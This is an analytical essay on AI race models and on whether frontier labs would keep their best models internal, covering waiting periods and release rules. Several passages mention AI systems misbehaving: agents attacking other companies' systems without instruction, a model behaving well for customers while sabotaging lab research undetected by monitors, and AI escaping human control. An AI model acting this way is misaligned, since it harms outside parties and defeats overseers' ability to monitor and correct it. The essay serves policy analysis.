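*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) comes closest to modeling a release decision. In its model, two rival states are learning about a dangerous technology, such as an AI weapon, and each has a knowledge level of 1, 2 or 3. In every round, each state can wait or deploy any version up to its level. A more capable version is more likely to win the contest, but the state understands it less well, so it is more likely to cause a disaster. A state that waits may learn more. At level 3, the technology is safe and certain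 to win. The winner gets 0, the loser gets −e, and both get −1 if there is a disaster.

The state that is behind may have the most reason to take a risk. Suppose it is sure to lose if it waits, while deploying now gives it a 9% chance of winning, an 11% chance of causing a disaster and an 80% chance of losing. If winning is worth 0, a disaster −1 and losing −0.6, deploying is worth −0.11 − 0.8 × 0.6 = −0.59, slightly better than the −0.60 from waiting. If losing is worth −0.3 instead, deploying is worth −0.35 and waiting is worth −0.30, so the state waits. A state that catches up can deploy an equally capable version with much less risk, because it understands the technology better.

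When losing would be very bad for the follower and its technology is good enough to have a real chance of winning, the follower deploys early, so a tie is safer than a gap. Otherwise the follower waits until it catches up, and the gap is safer. The leader sometimes deploys early too, to end the race before a desperate follower causes a disaster.

Making the technology safer can also raise the overall chance of a disaster. In one example with low enmity, both states always deploy their most powerful version if it has less than about a 17% chance of causing a disaster. If the chance is above about 20%, neither deploys while one of them is ahead. Cutting the risk from 21% to 16% could therefore make a disaster more likely, because both states would then always deploy.

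For AI labs, this means a large lead might make a follower release an unfinished model, even if the leader feels no pressure. But the modeled contest ends when one side wins, so a follower that waits may lose everything. A real follower can still earn money by selling a weaker model cheaply, so it has less reason to gamble.

### When a leader waits for its follower

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study how fast companies develop AI when going too fast could ruin all of them. In their model, two firms choose their speed at every moment, from zero to full speed. A safety threshold, which represents progress in safety research and institutions, rises at a fixed rate below full speed. There is no danger as long as the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. Above it, a disaster could happen at any time and would permanently end both firms' profits. Until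 a disaster happens, each firm's profit rises with its own capability and falls with its rival's.

Suppose, using invented figures, that full-speed development raises a firm's profit by 20% a month, while its rival's full-speed development lowers it by 10% a month. The threshold rises at half full speed. Each firm's profit grows by 10% a month if both race, and by 5% a month if both slow to the threshold's speed, which Fudenberg and Koh call pacing. Both are better off pacing if racing carries more than a 5% risk of disaster per month.

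A leader that slows down while its follower keeps racing gives up more, because its profit growth falls from 10% a month to zero. Slowing down alone is worth it only if the risk is above 10%. There are therefore three cases:

- Below 5%, the firms race.
- Between 5% and 10%, racing and pacing are both equilibria, meaning that neither firm can gain by changing its plan alone. The result depends on what each firm expects the other to do.
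- Above 10%, pacing is still an equilibrium, but racing forever is not.

In general, the two cutoffs are (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, where α is the growth a firm gains by developing at full speed, β is the growth it loses when its rival does, and g is the threshold's speed as a fraction of full speed. Faster progress on safety lowers both cutoffs, because pacing then means giving up less growth. If the threshold rose at 90% of full speed, the cutoffs would be 1% and 2%.

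In the pacing equilibrium, a leader at the threshold slows to the threshold's speed while the follower races to catch up, and then both move at that speed. The leader can slow down because only the most capable model creates danger, so the follower adds none while it is behind. The follower hurries because the leader would be less willing to wait for a slow one. A leader slightly above the threshold may stop completely until safety catches up. If it is too far above, waiting isn't worthwhile, so it keeps racing.

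A bigger lead over the follower can make the leader less willing to slow down. In one example, the leader is at the threshold, racing carries an 8% monthly risk, and firms discount future profits by 15% a month. The discount rate has to be this high because the model assumes that profits never stop growing. If the leader is ahead by one month of full-speed work, slowing down is worth 9.1 times its current monthly profit and racing 7.7 times. If it is five months ahead, slowing down is worth only 7.4 times, so it races. Slowing down is worth less with the bigger lead because the follower would need ten months to close the gap, and the leader would be holding back alone until then.

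Fudenberg and Koh model how fast firms develop AI. In their setup, a firm cannot finish a model and withhold it, because its profit depends on everything it has built.

### What changes if progress is hidden?

Fudenberg and Koh then add a fixed lag between building a model and deploying it. Rivals see a model only once it is deployed, which is also when it starts to create profit and danger. If the lag is four months, a firm that secretly speeds up can race for four months before its rival notices. If the threshold moves at half of full speed, the firm gains a lead worth two months of full-speed work.

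A longer lag therefore increases the temptation to break an understanding to go slowly. In the example above, with a 6% monthly risk, the understanding can last only if the lag is no more than about two months. With an 8% risk, it can last with a lag of up to about eight months, and above 10% it can last with any lag. Actual lags are in this range, from six weeks for Mythos Preview to about six months for GPT-4.

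Keeping models internal for longer could therefore make it harder for labs to trust each other to slow down. Labs could solve this problem without releasing models sooner. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators such as METR could report on internal progress before deployment. The race model assumes that unreleased AI models are harmless, which is doubtful because some have already broken into other companies' systems.

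An earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), considers firms that can stop developing but never restart. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, both eventually stop, though the leading technology gets at least as far as a monopolist would take it. If the news travels slowly enough, both may keep going until there is a disaster. But better monitoring does not always help. If the firms only partly trust each other, faster news can tempt each to wait for the other to stop first.

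Armstrong and colleagues reach nearly the opposite conclusion about information. In their two-team example, the chance of disaster is 67% if everyone's capabilities are public, but only 50% if nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. The teams choose a safety level once and can't respond to each other later, so information can't help them build trust. Labs make this choice repeatedly, so Fudenberg and Koh's models are a better guide to their behavior.

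*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) finds that countries compete less when they learn they are far apart in the race, but cut safety sharply when they learn they are close.

The time available to respond to a secret advance can also shrink. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) considers a country that is six months behind the leader and would need 12 months to catch up if the leader stopped. It takes that long because the follower gets most of its early progress by copying, and there is less to copy as the gap closes. If both countries pause but keep adding computing power, the capability gap stays the same, but after two years the follower could close it in less than six months.

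The six-month lead and the 12-month catch-up time are assumptions. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) attributes them to the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that estimated a lead of four to eight months and a catch-up time of about a year.

### Eighteen months or 69

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates how much competition between AI labs speeds up development. In the model, three equal labs start with AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and race to build AI that is better than human scientists in every field. During this takeoff period, each lab uses 5% of its computing power for safety, chooses what share to use for making its models more capable, and uses the rest to serve customers.

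Arriving earlier improves a lab's chance of winning a commercial prize, though the first to arrive doesn't always win. A lab a year ahead of two rivals that are level with each other has a 55% chance of winning, compared with 33% if all three are level. A catastrophe caused by any lab would wipe out the value of all three. More time lets safety research reduce that danger.

Gan compares the race with a common rule that sets the same research share for every lab to maximize their total expected value. Delay itself loses little value, because the labs discount the future by 0.25% a month. Under the common rule, they accept another month of delay if it reduces the total risk, summed over all months, by at least 0.25 percentage points. A racing lab accepts the delay only if the same slowdown by all three labs would reduce the total risk by at least 8.3 points.

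A racing lab demands so much because slowing down alone removes only a third as much danger as all three labs slowing down together, which raises the requirement from 0.25 to 0.75. The lab would also lose some of its chance at the prize, which adds another 7.5.

| Situation | Computing spent on capability research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
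| Labs race, but each counts all the danger it adds | 3.1% | About 37 months | 33% |
| Arriving early doesn't help win the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The race adds 69 percentage points of risk compared with the common rule. Removing the contest for the prize first eliminates 63 of those points, or 91%. But if each lab first has to count all the danger it adds, removing the contest afterwards eliminates only 39% of the 69 points. These two shares average 65%. If the race's risk of catastrophe is 25% instead of 75%, the average falls to 44%, so the contest is not always the larger cause of the added risk.

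The top row of the table is assumed. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from an AI Futures Project scenario, assumed that racing labs would spend half of their computing on capability research, and then set the strength of the contest to produce that share. The model can therefore show how much labs would slow down if competition were the reason they race this fast, but not whether competition is the reason.

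The 69-month figure also depends on computing power doubling every six months, whatever the labs do. Computing power would grow about 2,900-fold over the 69 months, which is why labs could finish while using only 0.06% of it for capability research. Investors might not keep paying for that growth if models hardly improved for years.

### Publishing everything at once

In Gan's model, labs would also slow down to the pace of the common rule if they all published their capability research immediately. Every discovery would move all three labs forward equally, so none could get ahead and win the prize by working faster. Each lab's work would also bring the benefits and dangers closer for all three equally, so each lab would weigh them as the whole industry would.

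Gan recognizes that real publication falls short of this ideal. A lab that publishes late keeps a head start, labs can do some research in private, and foreign rivals can read published research. Releasing a model is even further from the ideal, because customers can use it without learning how the lab trained it, so frequent releases by themselves would not stop the race.

Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, consider a more limited kind of sharing, in which the leader shares some discoveries and the follower agrees in return not to pursue a dangerous technology. When the reward for being ahead is high, this deal prevents a race only if the gap between them is neither too large nor too small.

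### The White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company agreed to have internal safety controls, a team to check that the controls work, an outside auditor, and an independent committee of its board to oversee the results. The Accord is voluntary, has no penalties, and sets no limit on how fast labs develop AI.

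Gan therefore predicts that the Accord will not slow the race. Each lab can still choose its own research share and still gains as much as before by arriving early. If the audits led every lab to raise the share of its computing used for safety from 5% to 25%, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 54%. But the labs would also raise the share used for capability research from 50% to 75%. If they used the same share for safety and followed a common rule on speed, the chance would be 4%.

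It would not help much either if one lab slowed down voluntarily. If it slowed to the pace the common rule would set, its two rivals would cut their research share only from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe would fall to 57%, a drop about a quarter as large as the one a common rule would achieve.

The prediction about speed follows almost directly from how Gan built the model, because audits in it can't stop a lab from training or launching anything. In reality, an audit might find a fault that delays a launch, as OpenAI's own tests did with GPT-6.1 Astra. The Accord could therefore slow releases even if it doesn't slow research.

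### Labs without customers

When the labs in Gan's model spend 25% of their computing on safety and 75% on capability research, they have none left to serve customers. The same is true when four labs race, because they spend 5% on safety and 95% on capability research. This doesn't reduce their payoffs, because Gan leaves out income from customers. A real lab that did this would lose its revenue and probably its investors, so the model exaggerates how much computing labs would divert from customers.

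Armstrong et al. and Stafford et al. also leave out regular sales, since their players compete for a single prize. Fudenberg and Koh include a steady profit, but it depends only on the two firms' capabilities. Their firms don't set prices, pay for chips, or have existing products whose sales a new AI model would displace.

*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) includes customers, but it is about how a regulator should divide one lab's computing between them and research. It cites the 2026 accounts of a frontier lab that spent at least 73% of its computing budget on work other than serving paying customers. Labs put most of their computing into such work, but sales to customers help pay for it.

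These models of AI races leave out revenue, so they can't show whether a lead lets a lab stop selling its best AI model. Adding revenue would give even a lab far ahead a reason to release its AI model, and would give a racing lab a reason to use less of its computing power for research.

### Caution, idleness or a sprint?

A front-runner with a very large lead usually has less to gain by going faster. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), a front-runner and a follower each choose between racing and a moratorium, and the front-runner's chance of winning grows with its lead. If racing multiplies a player's odds of winning by 2.7, racing while the follower pauses raises the front-runner's chance from 50% to 73% when the two are level, but only from 95% to 98% when its lead is large.

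But the lead may have to be very large before a lab has much reason to slow down. In Gan's model, three labs start level, and each month a lab saves raises its expected payoff by about 2.5% by improving its chance of winning the prize. By the same formula, a lab already a year ahead still gains about 2.1% for each month it saves, because a year's lead is far from enough to guarantee the prize.

The models give different results for how a leader behaves when it is well ahead. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, it takes more safety precautions. In older patent-race models, it can slow down once its rivals give up. In the example based on Fudenberg and Koh, at moderate risk, a leader that is five months ahead races, while one that is a month ahead slows down. The results differ mainly because the models make different assumptions about how the race ends. A leader that is sure to win can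 be careful without losing the race, but one whose profits keep growing with its capability always has something to gain by continuing.

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of participants race each other by repeatedly choosing between safe development, which moved them one step forward, and unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and had a higher immediate payoff. A player who won or tied could suffer a setback at the end, and each of their own unsafe choices made this more likely. The maximum risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

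The researchers did not find either of the two effects they had set out to test. Players facing a maximum risk of 90% were no more careful than those facing 60%, and players' general attitude to risk did not predict their choices. In a later exploratory analysis of 338 participants, the most reliable predictor of an unsafe choice was that the opponent had just made one.

Being ahead made players more careful if both had just chosen safely, though this effect was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest versions of the analysis. Being ahead did not have the same effect on players who had just made an unsafe choice. A lab that got its lead by cutting corners might similarly keep cutting them, but the players were individuals in a short game, with no customers, investors or safety teams to answer to.

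## When could a leading lab stop matching rivals in public?

Most models of AI races leave out customers and investors, who give even a lab far ahead a reason to keep launching. Such a lab could stop matching its rivals' public models without hurting itself if five conditions held:

- Rivals' public models are well below the leader's best internal model.
- Computing power earns more in research than in serving customers.
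- The lab can pay its bills without selling its newest model.
- Rivals can't copy what it withholds.
- Its advantage grows faster than followers catch up.

A lab would need all five conditions to stop selling new models altogether, but fewer to keep only its best model for itself, because it could still sell a weaker one.

### Are rivals far enough behind?

Judging by public models, no lab is far enough ahead to ignore the others. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing on November 30, 2026, that American frontier labs "are rarely more than a few months apart". OpenAI matched Claude Fable 5.2 in eight days.

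To stop matching rivals in public, a lab needs an internal model that is far better than anything its rivals sell and well ahead of the best unreleased model a rival could launch within a few weeks. Anthropic and OpenAI both reportedly meet the first condition.

Automated research can widen the gap in capability, but it won't lengthen the leader's lead in time if followers speed up as soon as their own models are good enough to do it too. Followers are already trying to automate their research. Constantin notes that the day before Amodei's essay came out, Google DeepMind credited self-improvement for a leap in its Gemini models.

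A lab that only wants to hold back its best model can do so with a constant lead. If it stays three months ahead, it can always keep up to three months of progress to itself. The lead has to grow only if the lab wants to give up its customers, because it must then develop something valuable enough to replace the lost revenue before a rival does.

### Is computing power worth more in research?

Anthropic's computing bill for the first half of 2026 was $8.9 billion. Most of it went to research and development, and less than a third to serving customers, according to *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026).

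These proportions don't show that research is more valuable than serving customers. A sensible lab moves chips from serving customers to research until an additional chip would be equally valuable in either use, which could happen with a third of its chips serving customers or with two thirds. A change in the proportions is more informative because it suggests that one use has become more valuable.

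*Dwarkesh on public model release* (AdamYedidia, 2026) quotes estimates from a leaked letter by Situational Awareness, an investment fund. By these estimates, Anthropic's own share of all Claude use rose from less than 10% in the first half of the year to about a third. Customers therefore went from using Claude more than nine times as much as Anthropic did to using it about twice as much.

This condition is the closest to being met in December 2026. However, customers' payments help buy the chips used for research. A lab that moved every chip to research would progress faster for a while, then struggle to pay for its next data center.

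### Could the lab pay its bills?

Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on computing (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). That is almost nine years of revenue at September's rate of more than $65 billion a year. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, points out that the company has committed to huge bills while its customers can leave at any time. If withholding its best model cost Anthropic a fifth of its revenue, it would lose about $13 billion a year, and its chip bills would stay the same.

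Investors might cover such a loss if they expected the hidden model to earn more later. On November 30, Anthropic disclosed that it had paused the general release of new frontier models until it improves the systems that check requests for misuse. Its shares rose about 8% in early trading that day (Parekh, 2026, *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*). This doesn't show that investors would accept a year without a new product, because the rise covers only one morning, the shares had been on the market for less than two weeks, and Anthropic kept selling its existing models.

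### Can it keep a secret?

Withholding a model works well against distillation, because copiers need the model's answers. In its September 2026 threat report, Anthropic counted nearly 200 million exchanges in distillation campaigns, according to *The attacks on Claude, caught and disclosed in daylight* (Linford, 2026). That is roughly twelve times the number in its earlier accusation against three Chinese labs.

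But a spy can copy the weights of an unreleased model, an employee can take its methods to a new job, and a rival can discover the same methods independently. Anthropic doesn't seem to think its own secrets are safe enough, since it delayed training its next models partly to protect their weights better. Amodei also wrote that the company had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

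A lab that withholds a model and then loses the weights to a thief has given up the sales without keeping the secret.

### Selling just enough

A leader can sell its best model, sell nothing new, or sell a model just good enough to beat its rivals' best.

Suppose, using invented figures, that the best rival model on sale scores 100 and the leader's current public model scores 98. The leader also has an internal model that scores 120, and can use it to train a small model that scores 103. The leader is three months ahead in research. If it sells the internal model immediately, rivals use that model in their own research and the lead shrinks to a month and a half. If it sells the small model instead, the lead stays at three months, because rivals already have something nearly as good.

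| Choice for the next three months | Profit from sales | Lead afterwards | Total value if each month of lead is worth $400 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release the 120 model | $1,200 million | 1.5 months | $1,800 million |
| Release nothing new | $300 million | 3 months | $1,500 million |
| Release the 103 model | $900 million | 3 months | $2,100 million |

Releasing the 120 model earns $300 million more than releasing the 103 model, but shortens the lead by a month and a half. It is the best choice only if a month of lead is worth less than $200 million. Releasing nothing is worse than releasing the 103 model whatever the lead is worth, because it gives up $600 million of profit and preserves no more of the lead. It could be the best choice only if the chips needed to serve the 103 model's customers would produce more than $600 million of value in research, after subtracting the cost of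 the chips.

If the best rival model scored 118 instead of 100, the leader would have to sell its best model, which scores 120, or one nearly as good to stay ahead. In this sense, a close rival can force a lab to release its best model.

The example assumes that a lab earns three quarters as much with a three-point lead as with a 20-point lead. That is plausible for routine work, but customers with very hard tasks might pay a lot for the other 17 points. A lab with many such customers has more reason to sell its best model.

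Selling a model that is just good enough to compete has two other advantages. A small model is usually cheaper to run, and the leader has a better model in reserve if a rival surprises it. But the reserve model helps only if the lab can launch it quickly, so the lab would have to build its safeguards before planning to sell it.

The leader could repeat this each time a rival caught up. Outsiders would see frequent launches, small improvements and a narrow lead, just as they would in a close race. Anthropic's five-point lead in November 2026 would fit either situation.

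### What researchers expected in 2025

Field and colleagues interviewed 25 researchers, and 17 expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve AI systems with advanced coding or research abilities for internal use. Six people gave mixed answers on whether labs would release models that could meaningfully speed up AI research, and three of those six thought it would depend on the company.

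| Reason | Interviews in which it came up |
|---|---|
| **For keeping models internal** | |
| Protecting a competitive advantage | 12 |
| Limited computing power | 10 |
| Security and the spread of capabilities | 6 |
| **For releasing them** | |
| Financial pressure | 10 |
| Government intervention | 7 |
| Business model and culture | 6 |
| Customers can find uses that the lab can't | 4 |
| Secrets will get out anyway | 3 |

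Each person could give several reasons, so the totals wouldn't show which side had the better case. One researcher classified the reasons, and nobody checked the work. Anthropic's Claude sorted the answers about internal or public release into categories.

A lab could act on some of the reasons for release without selling its strongest model. A researcher at a frontier lab argued that labs have "vast incentives" to trade with the rest of the world, because they know much less about other fields than about AI. But a lab can sell to hospitals and law firms without selling them its best model for AI research, and some interviewees expected labs to sell restricted versions. Similarly, a lab under financial pressure needs revenue, but not necessarily from its strongest model.

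### Will release become a bad deal?

Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a technology podcast, argues in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models* (2026) that the leading lab will have less and less reason to release its best models, because the drawbacks of releasing them will grow while the benefits shrink.

Before a launch, a lab has to build safeguards and an interface, set up secure systems with its cloud partners, and deal with legal questions and publicity. It also has to train the model in skills that customers want but AI research doesn't need, such as designing slides. This work takes time away from improving AI, and the same delay loses more progress as research speeds up. Patel also expects launches to become unpopular once AI can do whole white-collar jobs, so a lab might avoid them for fear of a government crackdown.

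On the other side, he thinks a lab will earn far more in the long run by being first to superintelligence than by getting some extra use out of its current models. He describes the labs as companies that automate AI research and serve customers along the way. The leaked fund letter supports this description of Anthropic. It estimates that more than 70% of the company's computing power went to training, experiments or its own use of Claude.

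Anthropic's pause on general releases fits the first half of the argument, that better models need better safeguards, because Anthropic had some models ready before their safeguards were good enough. But a lab that sells a weaker model still has to pay for the interface, the lawyers and much of the publicity, which is a reason to leave the market entirely rather than sell weaker models.

The second half of the argument is weaker because rivals are automating their research too. A leader that gave up its customers might still not reach superintelligence first, and the rival that served them could spend the revenue on chips. Patel expects that labs will eventually be able to continue their research without customers. Anthropic, which plans to spend up to $567 billion, still needs them.

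### How *AI 2027* has held up

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) is a forecast from April 2025 in the form of a story. Its fictional leading lab, OpenBrain, starts three to nine months ahead of its rivals and lets their progress decide what it sells:

- In early 2026, several public models match OpenBrain's public model, Agent-0. It responds by releasing Agent-1, which it has already been using for research.
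- In January 2027, it keeps the new Agent-2 internal. The official reason is danger, but OpenBrain also wants to concentrate on automated research.
- In July 2027, other American labs release models nearly as good as the ones OpenBrain had in January. OpenBrain responds with Agent-3-mini, which is weaker and ten times cheaper to use than its internal Agent-3 but still much better than anything else on sale.

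In the AI 2027 scenario, OpenBrain sells only as much as it needs to, plus a generous margin. Chinese spies steal Agent-2's weights in February, so secrecy protects the company less than it had hoped.

*AI 2027* correctly forecast that a leading lab would withhold a model and give danger as the reason. Anthropic did so with Mythos Preview in April 2026, nine months before OpenBrain does in the scenario. But Anthropic went back to selling its best class of model much sooner than OpenBrain. According to *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026), Amodei later said the company had held Mythos back for four months. Anthropic launched Fable 5 while it was still ahead of its rivals.

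The story underestimated how much money a leader would give up by leaving the market. In the story, OpenBrain earns $35 billion in 2026, but Anthropic's annualized revenue was nearly twice that by September. The story also overestimated the gap between the top labs, at least for models on sale.

The long period of withholding has not started yet. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that progress on measurable predictions was about 65% as fast as in the story, and they raised this to about 75% in July 2026. At 75%, the story's January 2027 events would happen around August 2027 and its July 2027 events around April 2028. These dates could be earlier because recent progress has been faster than the long-run trend.

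### Which way would governments push?

Seven of the researchers interviewed in 2025 thought governments might stop labs from keeping advanced research models to themselves. One said "the FBI would raid them". Others expected gradual rules on transparency, testing and access for government agencies.

In 2026 the US government mostly restricted releases. It interrupted the sale of Fable 5 for almost three weeks. *Dario Altman*, an article on a commentary site, describes how OpenAI first gave GPT-5.6 to about 20 organizations on June 26, after the government had approved each one. An executive order earlier that month had called the process voluntary.

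A government that can block releases but not internal use gives labs another reason to keep their best models internal. According to Lifland's *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), Amodei's proposed law would avoid this by letting the government block both. Lifland agrees that the government should have this power, because he trusts it more than he trusts the companies to weigh the risks.

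### Making labs wait before using a new model

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei (2026) argued that labs should improve their models more slowly. He worried that AI had begun to speed up its own development, and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked other companies' systems without being told to. He proposed putting outside evaluators inside every frontier lab, getting companies in democracies to agree on limits, and trying to coordinate with countries such as China. Evaluators would also make hidden progress easier to detect, which Fudenberg and Koh consider important for maintaining an agreement to slow down.

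His second essay, in November, proposed requiring a lab that trained a significantly better model to wait before using it to improve future models. The wait would be perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, and a government agency could make it much longer. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait on its own, as an experiment.

BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), a Reuters story, described the difference between 14 days and 60 to 90 days as a sign of how much pressure labs are under from investors and rivals. An example shows how large that pressure could be. Suppose a lab three months ahead trains a model that would double its research speed. If it alone waits 90 days, it works at half its possible speed and loses 45 days of progress, which is half its lead. If it waits 14 days, it loses only a week. If every lab has to wait 90 days, the leader keeps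 its whole lead.

The mathematician Olle Häggström rejects this excuse. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he calculates that if AI is six generations from escaping human control, waiting 14 days before each generation would delay disaster by only 84 days. He argues that a company that might destroy the world should take any chance to delay doing so, whatever its competitors do.

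Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, criticizes the idea that Anthropic must lead to make other labs safer. Anthropic's racing also encourages them to race, and Amodei accepts that a lab can influence others to some extent from second place. If so, Anthropic could wait longer and give up some of its lead without losing all its influence.

Lifland supports waiting periods but wants longer ones. He would prefer to pause AI research as soon as possible and negotiate an international slowdown. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) separately estimates how much time the waits would gain.

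| Wait after each new model | Delay to full automation of AI research (Lifland) | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | Delay to superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 2 weeks | 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 days | About 2 months (for 60 to 90 days) | 3.5 to 5 months (for 60 to 90 days) | 126 days |

The delays are short because a lab can continue its research with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Both estimates are far below the "extra year or two" that Amodei hoped to gain by slowing down, but they both rely on the AI Futures Project's modeling, so they don't independently confirm each other. Lifland also estimated that Anthropic's six-week delay to its next training run would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks the true figure is slightly higher.

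A waiting period before a lab can use a new model to build the next one would also increase the incentive to release. During the wait, the lab gains less by keeping the model internal, and serving customers may be the most profitable use of it. A 14-day wait is too short to make much difference, because preparing a launch usually takes longer. Even with a 90-day wait, a lab far ahead might leave the model idle to keep rivals from learning from it.

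### Requiring release first

Patel's amendment would remove that option by barring a lab from using a model to build its successor until the model had been available to the public for at least 90 days. Suppose a lab finishes a model on January 1 and needs two months to prepare the launch. Under Amodei's rule with a 90-day wait, it could use the model for research from April 1. Under Patel's, it would have to wait until May 30, and each week it cut from the launch preparations would let that research start a week earlier. Even a lab with no close rival would then have a strong reason to release its best model quickly.

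Patel's main argument is that if a lab doesn't trust its safeguards enough to let the public use a model, it shouldn't trust the model to build an even more powerful one. He would let labs take time to test their models and let the public version refuse to help with frontier AI research. He would have let Anthropic use Mythos for its own research only once Fable was on sale.

AdamYedidia found most of this convincing, but doubted that 90 days of public use without trouble would be good evidence that a model is safe to use for building its successor. A model might behave well for customers and still sabotage research, where it has more access and more to gain.

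A model could be safe enough for a lab's staff while its safeguards against misuse are still too weak for the public, because the lab's researchers are much less likely to ask it for help with a biological weapon. Patel replies that if monitors miss a customer building a weapon, they would also miss an AI agent sabotaging the lab. That is a good reason to improve the monitors, but some safeguards, such as blocking dangerous biology questions, matter mainly for outside users.

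Regulators would also have to decide what counts as a release. A lab could technically release its best model but charge 100 times the normal price, limit each customer to a few questions a day, or weaken the public version so much that hardly anyone would choose it. Patel's exception for AI research would let a lab sell a model without the ability that matters most for its lead.

Published data on how labs use their computing power would make such tricks easier to spot. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that outsiders track computing use, along with how much AI research is done by AI and how well people oversee AI agents. If a lab released a model but used almost no computing power to serve it, a regulator could reasonably conclude that the release was only for show.
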